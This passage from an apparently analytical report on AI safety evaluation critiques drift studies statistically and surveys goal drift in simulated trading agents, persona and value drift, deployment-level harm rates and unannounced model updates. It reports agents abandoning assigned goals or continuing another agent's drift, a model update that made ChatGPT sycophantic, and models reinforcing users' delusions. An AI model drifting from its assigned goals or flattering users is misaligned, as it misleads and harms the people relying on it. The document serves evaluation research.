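Dongre and colleagues describe the correlations as below −0.7 and say that reminders consistently shift the equilibrium downward. However, two of the six correlations are weaker than −0.7, and the equilibrium of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose with reminders. The first row is also hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 is itself the reference, and Dongre and colleagues report elsewhere that its divergence from itself is below 0.05.

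### What a negative slope can show

Throws of a die produce the same kind of negative slope. After a six, the next throw is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher, although no throw influences the next. In general, if $D_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t$ with independent noise $\varepsilon_t$ of variance $\sigma^2$, the change is $\varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t$, and

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_t,\ \varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t)}=-1,\qquad \text{correlation}=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma}=-0.71.$$

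Independent, normally distributed noise would give a value of −0.69 for the rank correlation that Dongre and colleagues used. Independent noise would also make the regression explain half the variance in the changes. In the six fits, it explained 28% to 72%, with an average of 53%.

Medical researchers have met this problem before. Many stroke patients seem to regain a fixed proportion of the movement they lost, and part of the evidence was a strong correlation between initial impairment and later change. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, defend the rule with other evidence, but agree that if initial and later impairment are unrelated, the correlation should be tested against −0.71, not zero. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials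 in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with very high pressure, an association that disappeared under more suitable statistical methods.

Short series bias the slope further downward. All six rank correlations in the table are possible with seven data points, so each fit probably used the seven changes in one eight-turn series, either from a single conversation or averaged over several. For a series of length $n$ in which a share $\phi$ of each deviation carries over, *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) gives an approximate bias of $-(1+3\phi)/n$ in the estimate of $\phi$ and calls the bias severe below 50 observations. With independent noise, $\phi$ is zero, so the average slope at this length would be about −1.1, compared with a median of −1.15 for the six slopes.

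Even a random walk, which never settles, tends to produce a negative slope in a short series. The regression estimates an average level from the same few points, so the walk's highest points always lie above that average. Statisticians know the slope's distribution from the Dickey–Fuller test for random walks, and Mikusheva (2007), in MIT lecture notes, describes the bias as "quite large in small samples". A standard approximation puts the average slope at $-5.3/n$, or −0.76 for seven changes, although it is rough for so few. Six slopes near or below −1 fit independent noise better than a random walk, but Dongre and colleagues rely on the sign of the slope, which is consistent with both.

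More conversations of the same length would not necessarily reduce the bias. *Back to Feedback* (2025) explains that when each series has its own average level, pooling more short series does not remove the bias. Longer runs reduce it. Ecologists face a similar problem when they test whether crowding slows population growth. In simulations for *Cross‐lags and the unbiased estimation of life‐history and demographic parameters*, the bias could exceed 60% in series of up to 20 steps and gradually shrank as the series approached 80 steps.

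The regression therefore cannot establish a restoring force. The flat averages are better evidence because they show that divergence did not grow quickly over eight to ten turns, but they do little to rule out slow growth. In the fit for Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points per turn. A steady rise of one point per turn would be only about 1.5 standard errors over eight turns, so a test would usually miss it. Over 100 turns, the same rise would take the divergence from 15 to about 115.

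Low divergence also doesn't guarantee that a model is pursuing its goal. GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation as the test model, so if the conversation pulls both models away from the goal in the same way, $D_t$ stays small. Conversely, a model that pursues its goal in a different style from GPT-4.1 has a high divergence. Neither case is strong evidence about harm.

### The effect of reminders

The regression slope also determines whether the estimated equilibrium is stable. Since $\lambda=1+b$, the Llama-3.1-8B fit with reminders has $\lambda=-1.44$. A deviation of 1 from the equilibrium would become −1.44 at the next turn, then 2.1, then −3.0. Dongre and colleagues give the drop in the equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 as an example of tighter alignment, but the fitted process would move away from 17.6 after any deviation.

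Their theory also puts an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium. With $e_t$ for the absolute value of $D_t-D^*$, it is

$$e_t\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon-\bar\delta}{1-\lambda}+e_0\lambda^t,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders. Only one of the six fits, for GPT-4.1 without reminders, has a $\lambda$ in the required range, although two others are so close to zero that noise could explain the difference. A more basic problem is that the bound cannot hold when reminders are stronger than the noise. In that case $\epsilon-\bar\delta$ is negative, and since $\lambda^t$ shrinks toward zero, the right side eventually becomes negative too. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\epsilon=1$, $\bar\delta=2$ and an initial distance of 4, it is zero at turn 1 and −1 at turn 2. An absolute value can't be less than −1. Yet this is the case in which Dongre and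 colleagues say that reminders shift the equilibrium downward.

The error comes from treating a reminder as if it canceled noise, when it actually moves the level. If every turn carries a reminder of constant strength $\delta$, the linear model settles around

$$D^*_\delta=D^*-\frac{\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

and the distance from this new level is at most $\lambda^t|D_0-D^*_\delta|+\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$. Even a weak reminder lowers the level, and no reminder narrows the band of noise around it.

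Dongre and colleagues gave only two reminders per run. With a slope near −1, almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next, so in this model a single reminder would lower the divergence for only one turn. A lasting effect would have to come from something $D_t$ leaves out, such as the reminder's text, which stays in the context.

Two other tests would be more informative. The first, which Goldsmith and colleagues recommend, compares the variance of early and late measurements. If conversations start alike and drift is a random walk, the variance between conversations is four times as large at turn 8 as at turn 2, but if drift has settled, the two are equal. The second test is to displace a model and see whether it returns, as it should if there is a restoring force. Research on goal drift has come close to this test.

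### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the portfolio's companies, while news articles and emails contained pressure to pursue profit instead. No stock served both goals, so an agent's trades showed which one it was following. Arike and colleagues tested four models with 20 random seeds and scored drift through action, mainly buying the wrong stocks, separately from drift through inaction, failing to sell wrong stocks bought earlier.

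When the system prompt stated the goal emphatically, pressure alone caused little drift. Agents drifted more when they first had to pursue the opposite goal and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the opposite goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and only by failing to sell. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action.

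Longer temporary phases led to more drift, but context length explains little of this. Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in almost every case. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They suggest that agents increasingly copy the pattern of their own past behavior, much as planted errors in a running sum lead to further errors. They regard this evidence as only suggestive. An agent that copies random text can't trade at all, so it gets the worst possible score whatever its goal.

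In another comparison, the models continued each other's histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never drifted through action in 240 runs of its own, but it did when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences in this comparison were not statistically significant, but the idea became the basis of a larger study.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models and ten seeds per experiment. They measured drift from the portfolio at each step:

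$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\cdot\frac{B_{\text{aligned}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $B$ is the amount of money invested in stocks that fit the goal, invested in stocks that conflict with it, or available in total. If the fund is fully invested, the score is the share invested in stocks that conflict with the goal. This score can return to zero after an early lapse, unlike the action score that Arike and colleagues had used, which was based on cumulative investments.

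When the goal was profit and the models were under constant pressure to care about emissions, every model except GPT-4o mini showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the other models continue, for ten steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

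In a harder version, GPT-4o mini followed a temporary instruction to reduce emissions for 32 steps, then ran for ten more after the goal changed to profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

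This failure makes the score depend on how much the agent inherits. If the fund receives the same amount at each step and prices don't change, an agent that inherits 30 steps' worth of wrong stocks, sells nothing and invests all new money correctly still scores 30/40, or 0.75, after ten steps. With 15 steps' worth, it scores 15/25, or 0.60. Models drifted more after the 32-step phase than after a 16-step one, but a larger inherited portfolio could explain some of the difference even if the longer history didn't influence their decisions more.

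In the takeover, the model inherits both a transcript and a portfolio, so the experiment doesn't show which causes the drift. A further test suggests that the transcript does. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Old holdings alone can't explain this, because a model that buys for the old goal is doing more than failing to sell what it already holds. However, a model may reasonably be unsure what to do when its instructions and its history conflict.

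The evidence is also limited. In the first takeover experiment, all ten seeds continued the same drifted run, so they show how much continuations vary, not how often a drifted history has this effect. In a second environment with five seeds, agents prioritized patients in an emergency room, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over under pressure. The assigned goal there was to put insured patients first, against pressure to treat the sickest first, so a high score means that an agent disobeyed its instructions in a way that might have saved lives.

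### Why clean starts miss inherited drift

A test that starts every run with an empty history can estimate how often agents begin to drift, but not how often they recover. Let $a$ be the chance per step that an agent on its goal begins to drift, and $r$ the chance per step that a drifted agent returns. As in the earlier example of an agent that sometimes gets stuck, the long-run share of drifted steps is $a/(a+r)$. Ten runs of 30 steps with no drift show, with 95% confidence, that $a$ is at most about 1%, if $a$ is constant and steps are independent. They give no information about $r$ because no run drifted. If $a$ is 1%, the long-run share is 2% for $r=0.5$ and 50% for $r=0.01$, and it approaches 100% if agents never recover.

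An agent can also inherit drift from another agent. If an agent takes over 5% of its tasks from a weaker agent that has already strayed, and always continues in the same direction, it will pursue the wrong goal in 5% of its tasks even though its drift rate from clean starts is zero. Evaluators can measure this by starting some runs from drifted histories, ideally many different ones, and recording how long each model takes to return to the original goal.

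These results are also difficult to reconcile with a single equilibrium. A process with one level and a restoring force returns to that level from any starting point. Qwen3-235B stayed near zero when it started there and moved further away when it started from a drifted history. Either drift can settle at more than one level, or the current amount of drift is not enough to predict later drift and a model of drift must also include the history. However, ten steps under continuing pressure are too few to rule out a slow return to a single level.

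### Persona and value drift in longer conversations

Goal drift concerns an assigned objective. Persona drift is a change in the character or manner a model normally presents, such as that of a neutral assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that drift accumulates, including findings of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and of compliance that declines as conversations get longer. One proposed cause is that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it.

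Real coding sessions show a different pattern. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions with up to 2,484 user turns each. At several points in a session, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. A model that usually says it has no preferences might choose Python after a long coding session. They rated how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. After one real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the meaningless text.

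The gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward. Most measurements used only a limited window of the session, which could hide accumulation, but a rerun with the full history gave the same pattern. The gap also persisted through compaction, in which software replaces older context with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the average change was only −0.03 points. An evaluator who saw a drop of 0.7 points in the first ten turns and assumed steady accumulation would predict a drop of 7 points by turn 100, which is impossible because the scale has only 3 points.

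Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the effect seems to depend on the context containing real agent work, not on the order of events. This fits a model with a separate "in a coding session" state better than one in which drift builds up over time. The size of the effect is much less certain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge model found an average gap of 0.165 points, but five judge models disagreed on its sign. The gap also varies widely across the models tested. In measurements from September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.2 points, GPT-6 had almost none, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

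*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found little drift in coding conversations, which seems to conflict with this, but the two studies measured different things. The paper identified a direction in the internal activations of three open models that separates the usual assistant from other characters, and tracked the models along it through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved far away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A model can remain a typical assistant while answering coding questions and still answer a personal question in an unusual way afterward.

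The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position along the axis, but for only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position. If so, drift would end soon after the user changed the subject. But messages in a conversation resemble each other, and the user's next message depends on what the model has said, so the latest message also contains information about earlier turns. Adding the previous position to the regression would show whether it improves the forecast.

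This study also provides the most direct evidence linking drift to harm. It used role prompts to move a model along the axis in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The model gave harmful answers more often at positions further from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

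When two models talk, drift seems to depend on which models are paired. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the text started out similar to that of other pairs, then moved toward a region of style and content typical of that model. Different topics and repeated runs led to similar regions, which is better evidence that drift settles than a negative regression slope. But the paper identified these regions from the final replies, and a conversation may still be changing when it stops. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku pulled its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A test with one simulated user may therefore find a level that doesn't apply with a different simulated user.

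Drift that settles is not reassuring if it settles at a bad level. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbolic messages with very few words. This end state is predictable, but an agent that reached it would be useless for its task.

Studies of values find early changes that averages can hide. In *Model vs. User* (2026), assistants expressed a value strongly in the first turn and then moved toward a milder level, closer to what the user favored. When self-direction conflicted with security, the average over the conversation suggested that one method of steering the assistant had worked in all three models, but in two of them the value had weakened well before the end. A single-turn test would have overstated how firmly those two models held it.

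*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports low rates of value drift among simulated people who talk to each other repeatedly. Under the stricter of two criteria, the rates range from 1.9% of personas with GPT-4o to 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. The paper compares each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, so a persona that abandons its assigned values in the first conversation and never returns to them counts as stable. Late changes are also harder to detect, because the whole history includes the early conversations. Comparing the last few conversations with the assigned values would detect both kinds of change.

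## Averages over many runs and the course of a single deployment

An average of Qwen3-235B's drift over clean starts and inherited histories would describe neither kind of run. The same problem can arise when evaluators use many test runs to predict one long deployment, because they assume that the process is ergodic, so that the *ensemble average* over the runs matches the *time average* over the deployment. If the process isn't ergodic, a harm rate can be correct for a population of deployments and wrong for every deployment in it.

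### A bet that grows on average and shrinks for most players

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* with a repeated coin toss. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. These factors average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% per toss. But a long series has about as many tails as heads, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ per toss, so the typical player loses about 5% each time.

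After 100 tosses, players who started with 100 have 13,150 on average, but the median player has 0.52. Only 14% of players are ahead, because finishing ahead takes at least 56 heads. A few very large fortunes account for the high average.

The factors themselves have the same average, 1.05, for one player over many tosses as for many players at one toss. The averages diverge only for wealth, because wealth is the product of the factors, and a product grows in the long run at the average *logarithm* of its factors:

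$$\frac{\ln 1.5+\ln 0.6}{2}=-0.053,\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \ln 1.05=+0.049.$$

### What carries over to safety

Harm rarely compounds the way wealth does in a repeated bet. If an agent leaks a record in 1% of runs, independently each time, the leaks add up rather than multiply, and one long deployment has the same leak rate as many short tests. But some harms end the process, and then a short-run average can mislead even without compounding.

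Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. For a single trip, the direct route is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on average and the safe route 80. A destroyed robot earns nothing from then on, however, so the expected total for $n$ trips on the direct route is

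$$90\,(0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^n)=8910\,(1-0.99^n).$$

This falls below the safe route's $80n$ from the 23rd trip onward. Expected value gives a sensible answer here as long as it covers the whole period of use, whereas in the bet, expected wealth is misleading over any number of tosses. The mistake is to measure one trip by an intact robot and multiply the result by the number of trips.

For a harm that ends a deployment, the useful figure is the chance that the harm has happened by a given date. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, calculate this for a simulated self-driving car whose journey stops at its first accident. They estimated how often the car meets hazards from human driving data, and assumed various failure rates for its software. With the higher of the two failure rates they assumed for the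 driving policy, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours exceeds 3% in the worst case, but it is well below 1% with a rate ten times lower.

### Two explanations for the same harm rate

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 deployments of an agent once each, and ten of the runs cause harm. One explanation is *shared risk*, in which every deployment has a 1% chance of causing harm in each run. Another is *faulty deployments*, in which 1% of deployments cause harm in every run and the rest never do. The test cannot distinguish them, because a single run in a randomly chosen deployment causes harm with probability 1% either way. The difference appears only when each deployment goes on running:

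| Over 100 runs per deployment | Shared risk | Faulty deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given deployment causes any harm | 63% | 1% |
| Harmful runs in a deployment that causes any | 1.6 on average | 100 |
| Chance of harm in the run after a harmful one | 1% | 100% |

If every run has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, about 63% of customers will be harmed at least once in 100 runs ($1-0.99^{100}$). If instead 1% of customers have a faulty deployment that causes harm on every run, and the other deployments never do, the average over all runs is the same but only 1% of customers are harmed. An evaluator who assumes the first case when the second is true will overestimate the number of harmed customers by a factor of 63 and greatly underestimate how much harm each of them suffers.

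Which explanation is worse depends on the harm. If one harmful run is about as bad as a hundred, for instance because it publishes a customer's whole database, shared risk is much worse. If every harmful run adds to the damage, the total is the same under both explanations, but faulty deployments concentrate it on a few customers. A regulator who cares only about the total number of harmful runs needs only the 1% figure.

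The remedies differ as well. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 deployments for up to 100 runs each and shuts each one down after its first harmful run. If the risk comes from ten deployments that always fail, this leaves ten harmful runs instead of 1,000. If all deployments share the risk, about 634 of them still cause harm once before being shut down. Requiring a clean trial run before launch also screens out deployments that always fail. Under shared risk, however, a deployment that passes the trial still has a 63% chance of causing harm in its next 100 runs, so an operator who relies on the trial would be badly overconfident.

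### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated runs reveal differences between deployments, just as they reveal frailty between tasks. The probability that two runs in the same deployment both cause harm is 0.01% if all deployments have the same risk, but 1% if the harm comes from faulty deployments.

The quickest test is to rerun each of the ten harmful deployments one time. If they are faulty, all ten will cause harm again, while under shared risk probably none will. Less extreme cases take more runs. If 10% of deployments each have a 10% chance of harm per run and the rest have none, the overall rate is again 1%, but we would expect only one of the ten reruns to cause harm. Rerunning each deployment ten times would produce about ten harmful runs, compared with about one under shared risk.

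The reruns should keep the deployment's prompt, tools and permissions but use new tasks, because harm that recurs on the same task may come from the task. They should also start from the deployment's state before the harmful run, because something that run left behind may otherwise cause the harm to recur.

Repeating runs is a poor way to look for faulty deployments in the first place. Suppose 1% of deployments are faulty and cause harm in 10% of their runs, and the evaluator can afford 1,000 runs in total:

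| Deployments tested | Runs in each | Chance of seeing any harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |

Even if faulty deployments failed on every run, an evaluator would need clean results from 299 different deployments to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty. A thousand clean runs in one deployment would be strong evidence about that deployment and almost none about the others. If deployments are easy to set up, it is best to test many of them once and then repeat runs in those where something went wrong.

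Repeated checks can also identify a hidden condition when each check is unreliable. Li considers a condition that takes one of two values and never changes, such as whether a configuration is faulty. If each of $D$ independent checks gives the wrong answer with probability $\rho<1/2$, the majority is wrong with probability at most

$$e^{-2D(1/2-\rho)^2}.$$

Combining 50 independent checks that are each wrong 30% of the time reduces the error rate to below 2%. Copies of the same check add nothing, so reading one cached answer 50 times is no more informative than reading it once. If the condition changes between checks, they also no longer measure the same thing.

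### Persistent differences between deployments

Deployments of the same model can have lasting differences. One customer's system prompt may tell the agent to act without asking for confirmation. Another customer may give the agent a tool that deletes files, or have users who regularly paste confidential records into their requests. Every run in a deployment shares that deployment's conditions, so the deployment's harm rate can stay above or below the average indefinitely.

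Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, analyzes the same problem for self-driving cars. Cars of one model may have the same risk in heavy city traffic, but some spend much more time there than others. If $w_i$ is the share of a car's miles driven in condition $i$, and $r_i$ is the chance of an accident per mile in that condition, the car's overall risk per mile is

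$$r=\sum_i w_i r_i.$$

In Popov's example, five cars each drive 100 miles in varying mixtures of five conditions, and none has an accident. Before these miles, the expected accident rate is 6.6 per 1,000 miles in the worst condition and 1.3 in the best. Updating the rates with all 500 miles gives an average of 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles for the fleet's mixture of conditions. But the first car, which rarely drives in the worst condition, has an expected rate of 1.8, while the third and fifth, which spend 45% of their miles in it, have an expected rate of 3.2. A claim that the cars have at most 3 accidents per 1,000 miles would be true of the fleet on average but false for the third and fifth cars.

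Popov invented these numbers after finding that accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail. The example therefore shows that a fleet average can hide dangerous cars, but not that this is common.

Popov (2026) adds in the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that the predicted risk can rise even without accidents. In the five-car example, the manufacturer at first assumes that cars drive 10% of their miles in the worst condition, but the fleet drives 25% of its miles there. Combining the old assumption with the new miles raises the predicted rate from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles, although the fleet drove all 500 miles without an accident. An evaluator who recorded only miles and accidents would have lowered the estimate.

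Popov proposes estimating each car's mixture of conditions from its own miles, but the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet. Evaluators of AI agents could do the same with conditions such as "can send email" or "acts without confirmation". Each customer would then get a separate forecast without needing thousands of runs of their own. But this method assumes that a condition carries the same risk in every deployment. In a version of the example where the third car has two accidents, the expected accident rate in the worst condition rises to 8.7 per 1,000 miles when estimated from that car's data alone, but only to 7.0 when estimated from the pooled data. If the accidents came from a defect in that one car, pooling would partly hide it.

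All of this requires a log that records which deployment each run came from. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a different omission, in which logs of driving software record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Omitting the deployment similarly loses information, because ten harmful runs spread across ten deployments look the same as ten in one deployment.

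### Training agents for the long run

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize its expected total reward, which is an ensemble average. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a version of the bet in which the agent chooses what fraction $\alpha$ of its wealth to stake on each toss. Expected wealth grows by a factor of $1+0.05\alpha$ per toss, so staking everything maximizes it. The long-run growth rate of a single agent's wealth is instead

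$$g(\alpha)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5\alpha)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4\alpha).$$

The long-run growth rate of wealth is highest at $\alpha=0.25$, at about 0.6% per toss. It is zero at $\alpha=0.5$ and negative above that. Agents trained on the bet with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did better than if they had staked everything, but still ended with less than they started with.

The agents learned to win once the researchers rewarded them for the change in a transformed value $h(R)$ instead of the change in wealth $R$. In this bet, gains and losses are proportional to wealth, so the right transformation is the logarithm. The reward for each toss is then $\ln(1+0.5\alpha)$ or $\ln(1-0.4\alpha)$, however rich the agent is. For a fixed stake, the average of these rewards over time equals their average across agents, and both are $g(\alpha)$. An algorithm that maximizes expected reward therefore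 also maximizes the growth of each agent's wealth. The researchers' method constructed $h$ without being given the logarithm, by estimating from recorded returns how the size of the rewards depends on $R$.

Training can use such a transformation only once there is a record of returns. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this requirement by maximizing a weighted mixture of expected reward and an estimate of the long-run growth rate. Their estimate adds up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps, takes the $N$th root of the sum's absolute value and restores the sign. Agents trained this way also win the bet.

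The treatment of negative sums is a safety concern. With $N=2$, a certain loss of 16 scores −4, while an even chance of losing 32 or nothing scores −2.8 on average. If harm counts as negative reward and learning averages these scores, the estimate favors a risk of large harm over a certain harm of the same average size.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, aim to make continually learning agents more cautious. One measure they use is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. They argue that existing risk measures don't suit such agents, because those measures either cover a period with a fixed end date or don't allow new information to change which option looks riskier. Their *ergodic risk measures* can be calculated from a limited stretch of recent experience. In simulations with two states, an agent switched to the safer state when its tolerance for risk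 fell.

But Rojas and Lee's method assumes that an agent's long-run results don't depend on where it starts, or that it can get from any state to any other. Neither condition holds if some deployments are faulty, others are sound, and neither kind can turn into the other. The second condition also fails if harm is permanent. In addition, a sound deployment's recent experience contains no information about harm in the faulty ones.

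Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the growth-based methods only in simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, and that nobody has a principled measure of how non-ergodic a task is. These methods may eventually help train agents that perform well over long deployments, but evaluators can't use them to determine whether an existing agent will do so.

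### Loose uses of "non-ergodic"

Li objects that "nonergodic agent" has no literal meaning without a stationary model. This objection applies to the bet, because the distribution of wealth keeps changing. The mixture of faulty and sound deployments is nonergodic in the literal sense, because its statistics stay constant and no deployment ever changes from one kind to the other.

The delivery robot is a borderline case even in Baumann and colleagues' tutorial. They count absorbing states, such as the robot's destruction, among the causes of non-ergodicity, but also define a weaker, asymptotic kind of ergodicity, which compares the time average with the ensemble average at late times. On the direct route both averages are zero, because every robot is eventually destroyed, so the process is ergodic in that sense. An operator told only that the process was "asymptotically ergodic" might be falsely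 reassured.

"Non-ergodic" can also be used to describe an ordinary change in the data. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, partly because human behavior and its environment are non-ergodic. They define the term by the difference between time and ensemble averages, but then use it to mean that the data in deployment differ from the data in training. Neither property implies the other. If someone replaces a fair die with a loaded one, the data change, although throws of each die are ergodic. If 1% of deployments are faulty both in testing and in use, the data come from the same distribution, but the process is non-ergodic. An evaluator can address the change of dice by testing with the new die, but needs repeated runs within each deployment to address the faulty deployments.

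## Changes in the model, its memory and its users after testing

Retesting an AI system after it changes works only if someone notices the change. After an evaluation, the vendor may update the system, the system may store notes from its own work, and its users may learn new ways to use or abuse it. A forecast from the old tests assumes that behavior is stationary over calendar time, meaning that none of these changes affects the chance of harm.

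Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1% of runs. After 900 runs, an update raises the rate to 2%, and the agent does another 100. The expected number of harmful runs is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, so an evaluator who pools all 1,000 runs estimates a rate of 0.29%. That is a correct average of the past runs, but neither version of the agent has that rate. The pooled estimate implies a 25% chance of at least one harmful run in the next 100, when the true chance is 87%. More data from before the update makes the error worse. With 9,900 earlier runs instead of 900, the estimate would be 0.12%. If the update had made the agent safer, pooling would overestimate the risk.

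If a fitted chain fails its checks, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises splitting agent logs into segments before pooling counts. Splitting removes the bias but leaves little data. Only 100 runs come from the current version, and even if none of them showed harm, they would rule out only harm rates above 3%.

### Updates under an unchanged name

The question dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported large changes on several tasks, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions, so the comparison did not reveal a hidden change.

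*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" behaved very differently in August and October 2025, although its name stayed the same. The paper tested the model in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who was drawn to conspiracies or showed signs of psychosis. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as protective behavior, such as suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Results for GPT-4o stayed about the same, so a difference in the test setup is a less likely cause. The size of the change is uncertain because there were only 14 opening prompts. The August results would have made the October model look much worse than it was.

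Other updates have made a system worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch.

Behavior can also change when the weights do not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model:

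| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 |
| After an idle hour, earlier reasoning disappeared on every turn | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 | April 20 |

The complaints were about the quality of the work rather than harm. Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The second change was a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so tests with short, fresh sessions could not find it. The third passed several weeks of internal testing before a 3% drop appeared on one evaluation in a broader set. Users' own logs can help reveal such changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted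 from researching first toward editing first.

Changing a model's reasoning settings after testing can also affect safety. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as that share grew. A safety test with reasoning on therefore does not cover a deployment where reasoning is turned off to save money. Shortening the reasoning may matter less, since a few hundred tokens of it were enough to hide most of the shift in behavior.

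To estimate how common unannounced changes are, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 35% chance of changing within six months of a test. But this average also combines providers with different rates. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, the chance of seeing no changes over that period would be 0.3%. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

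### Memory and agents that modify themselves

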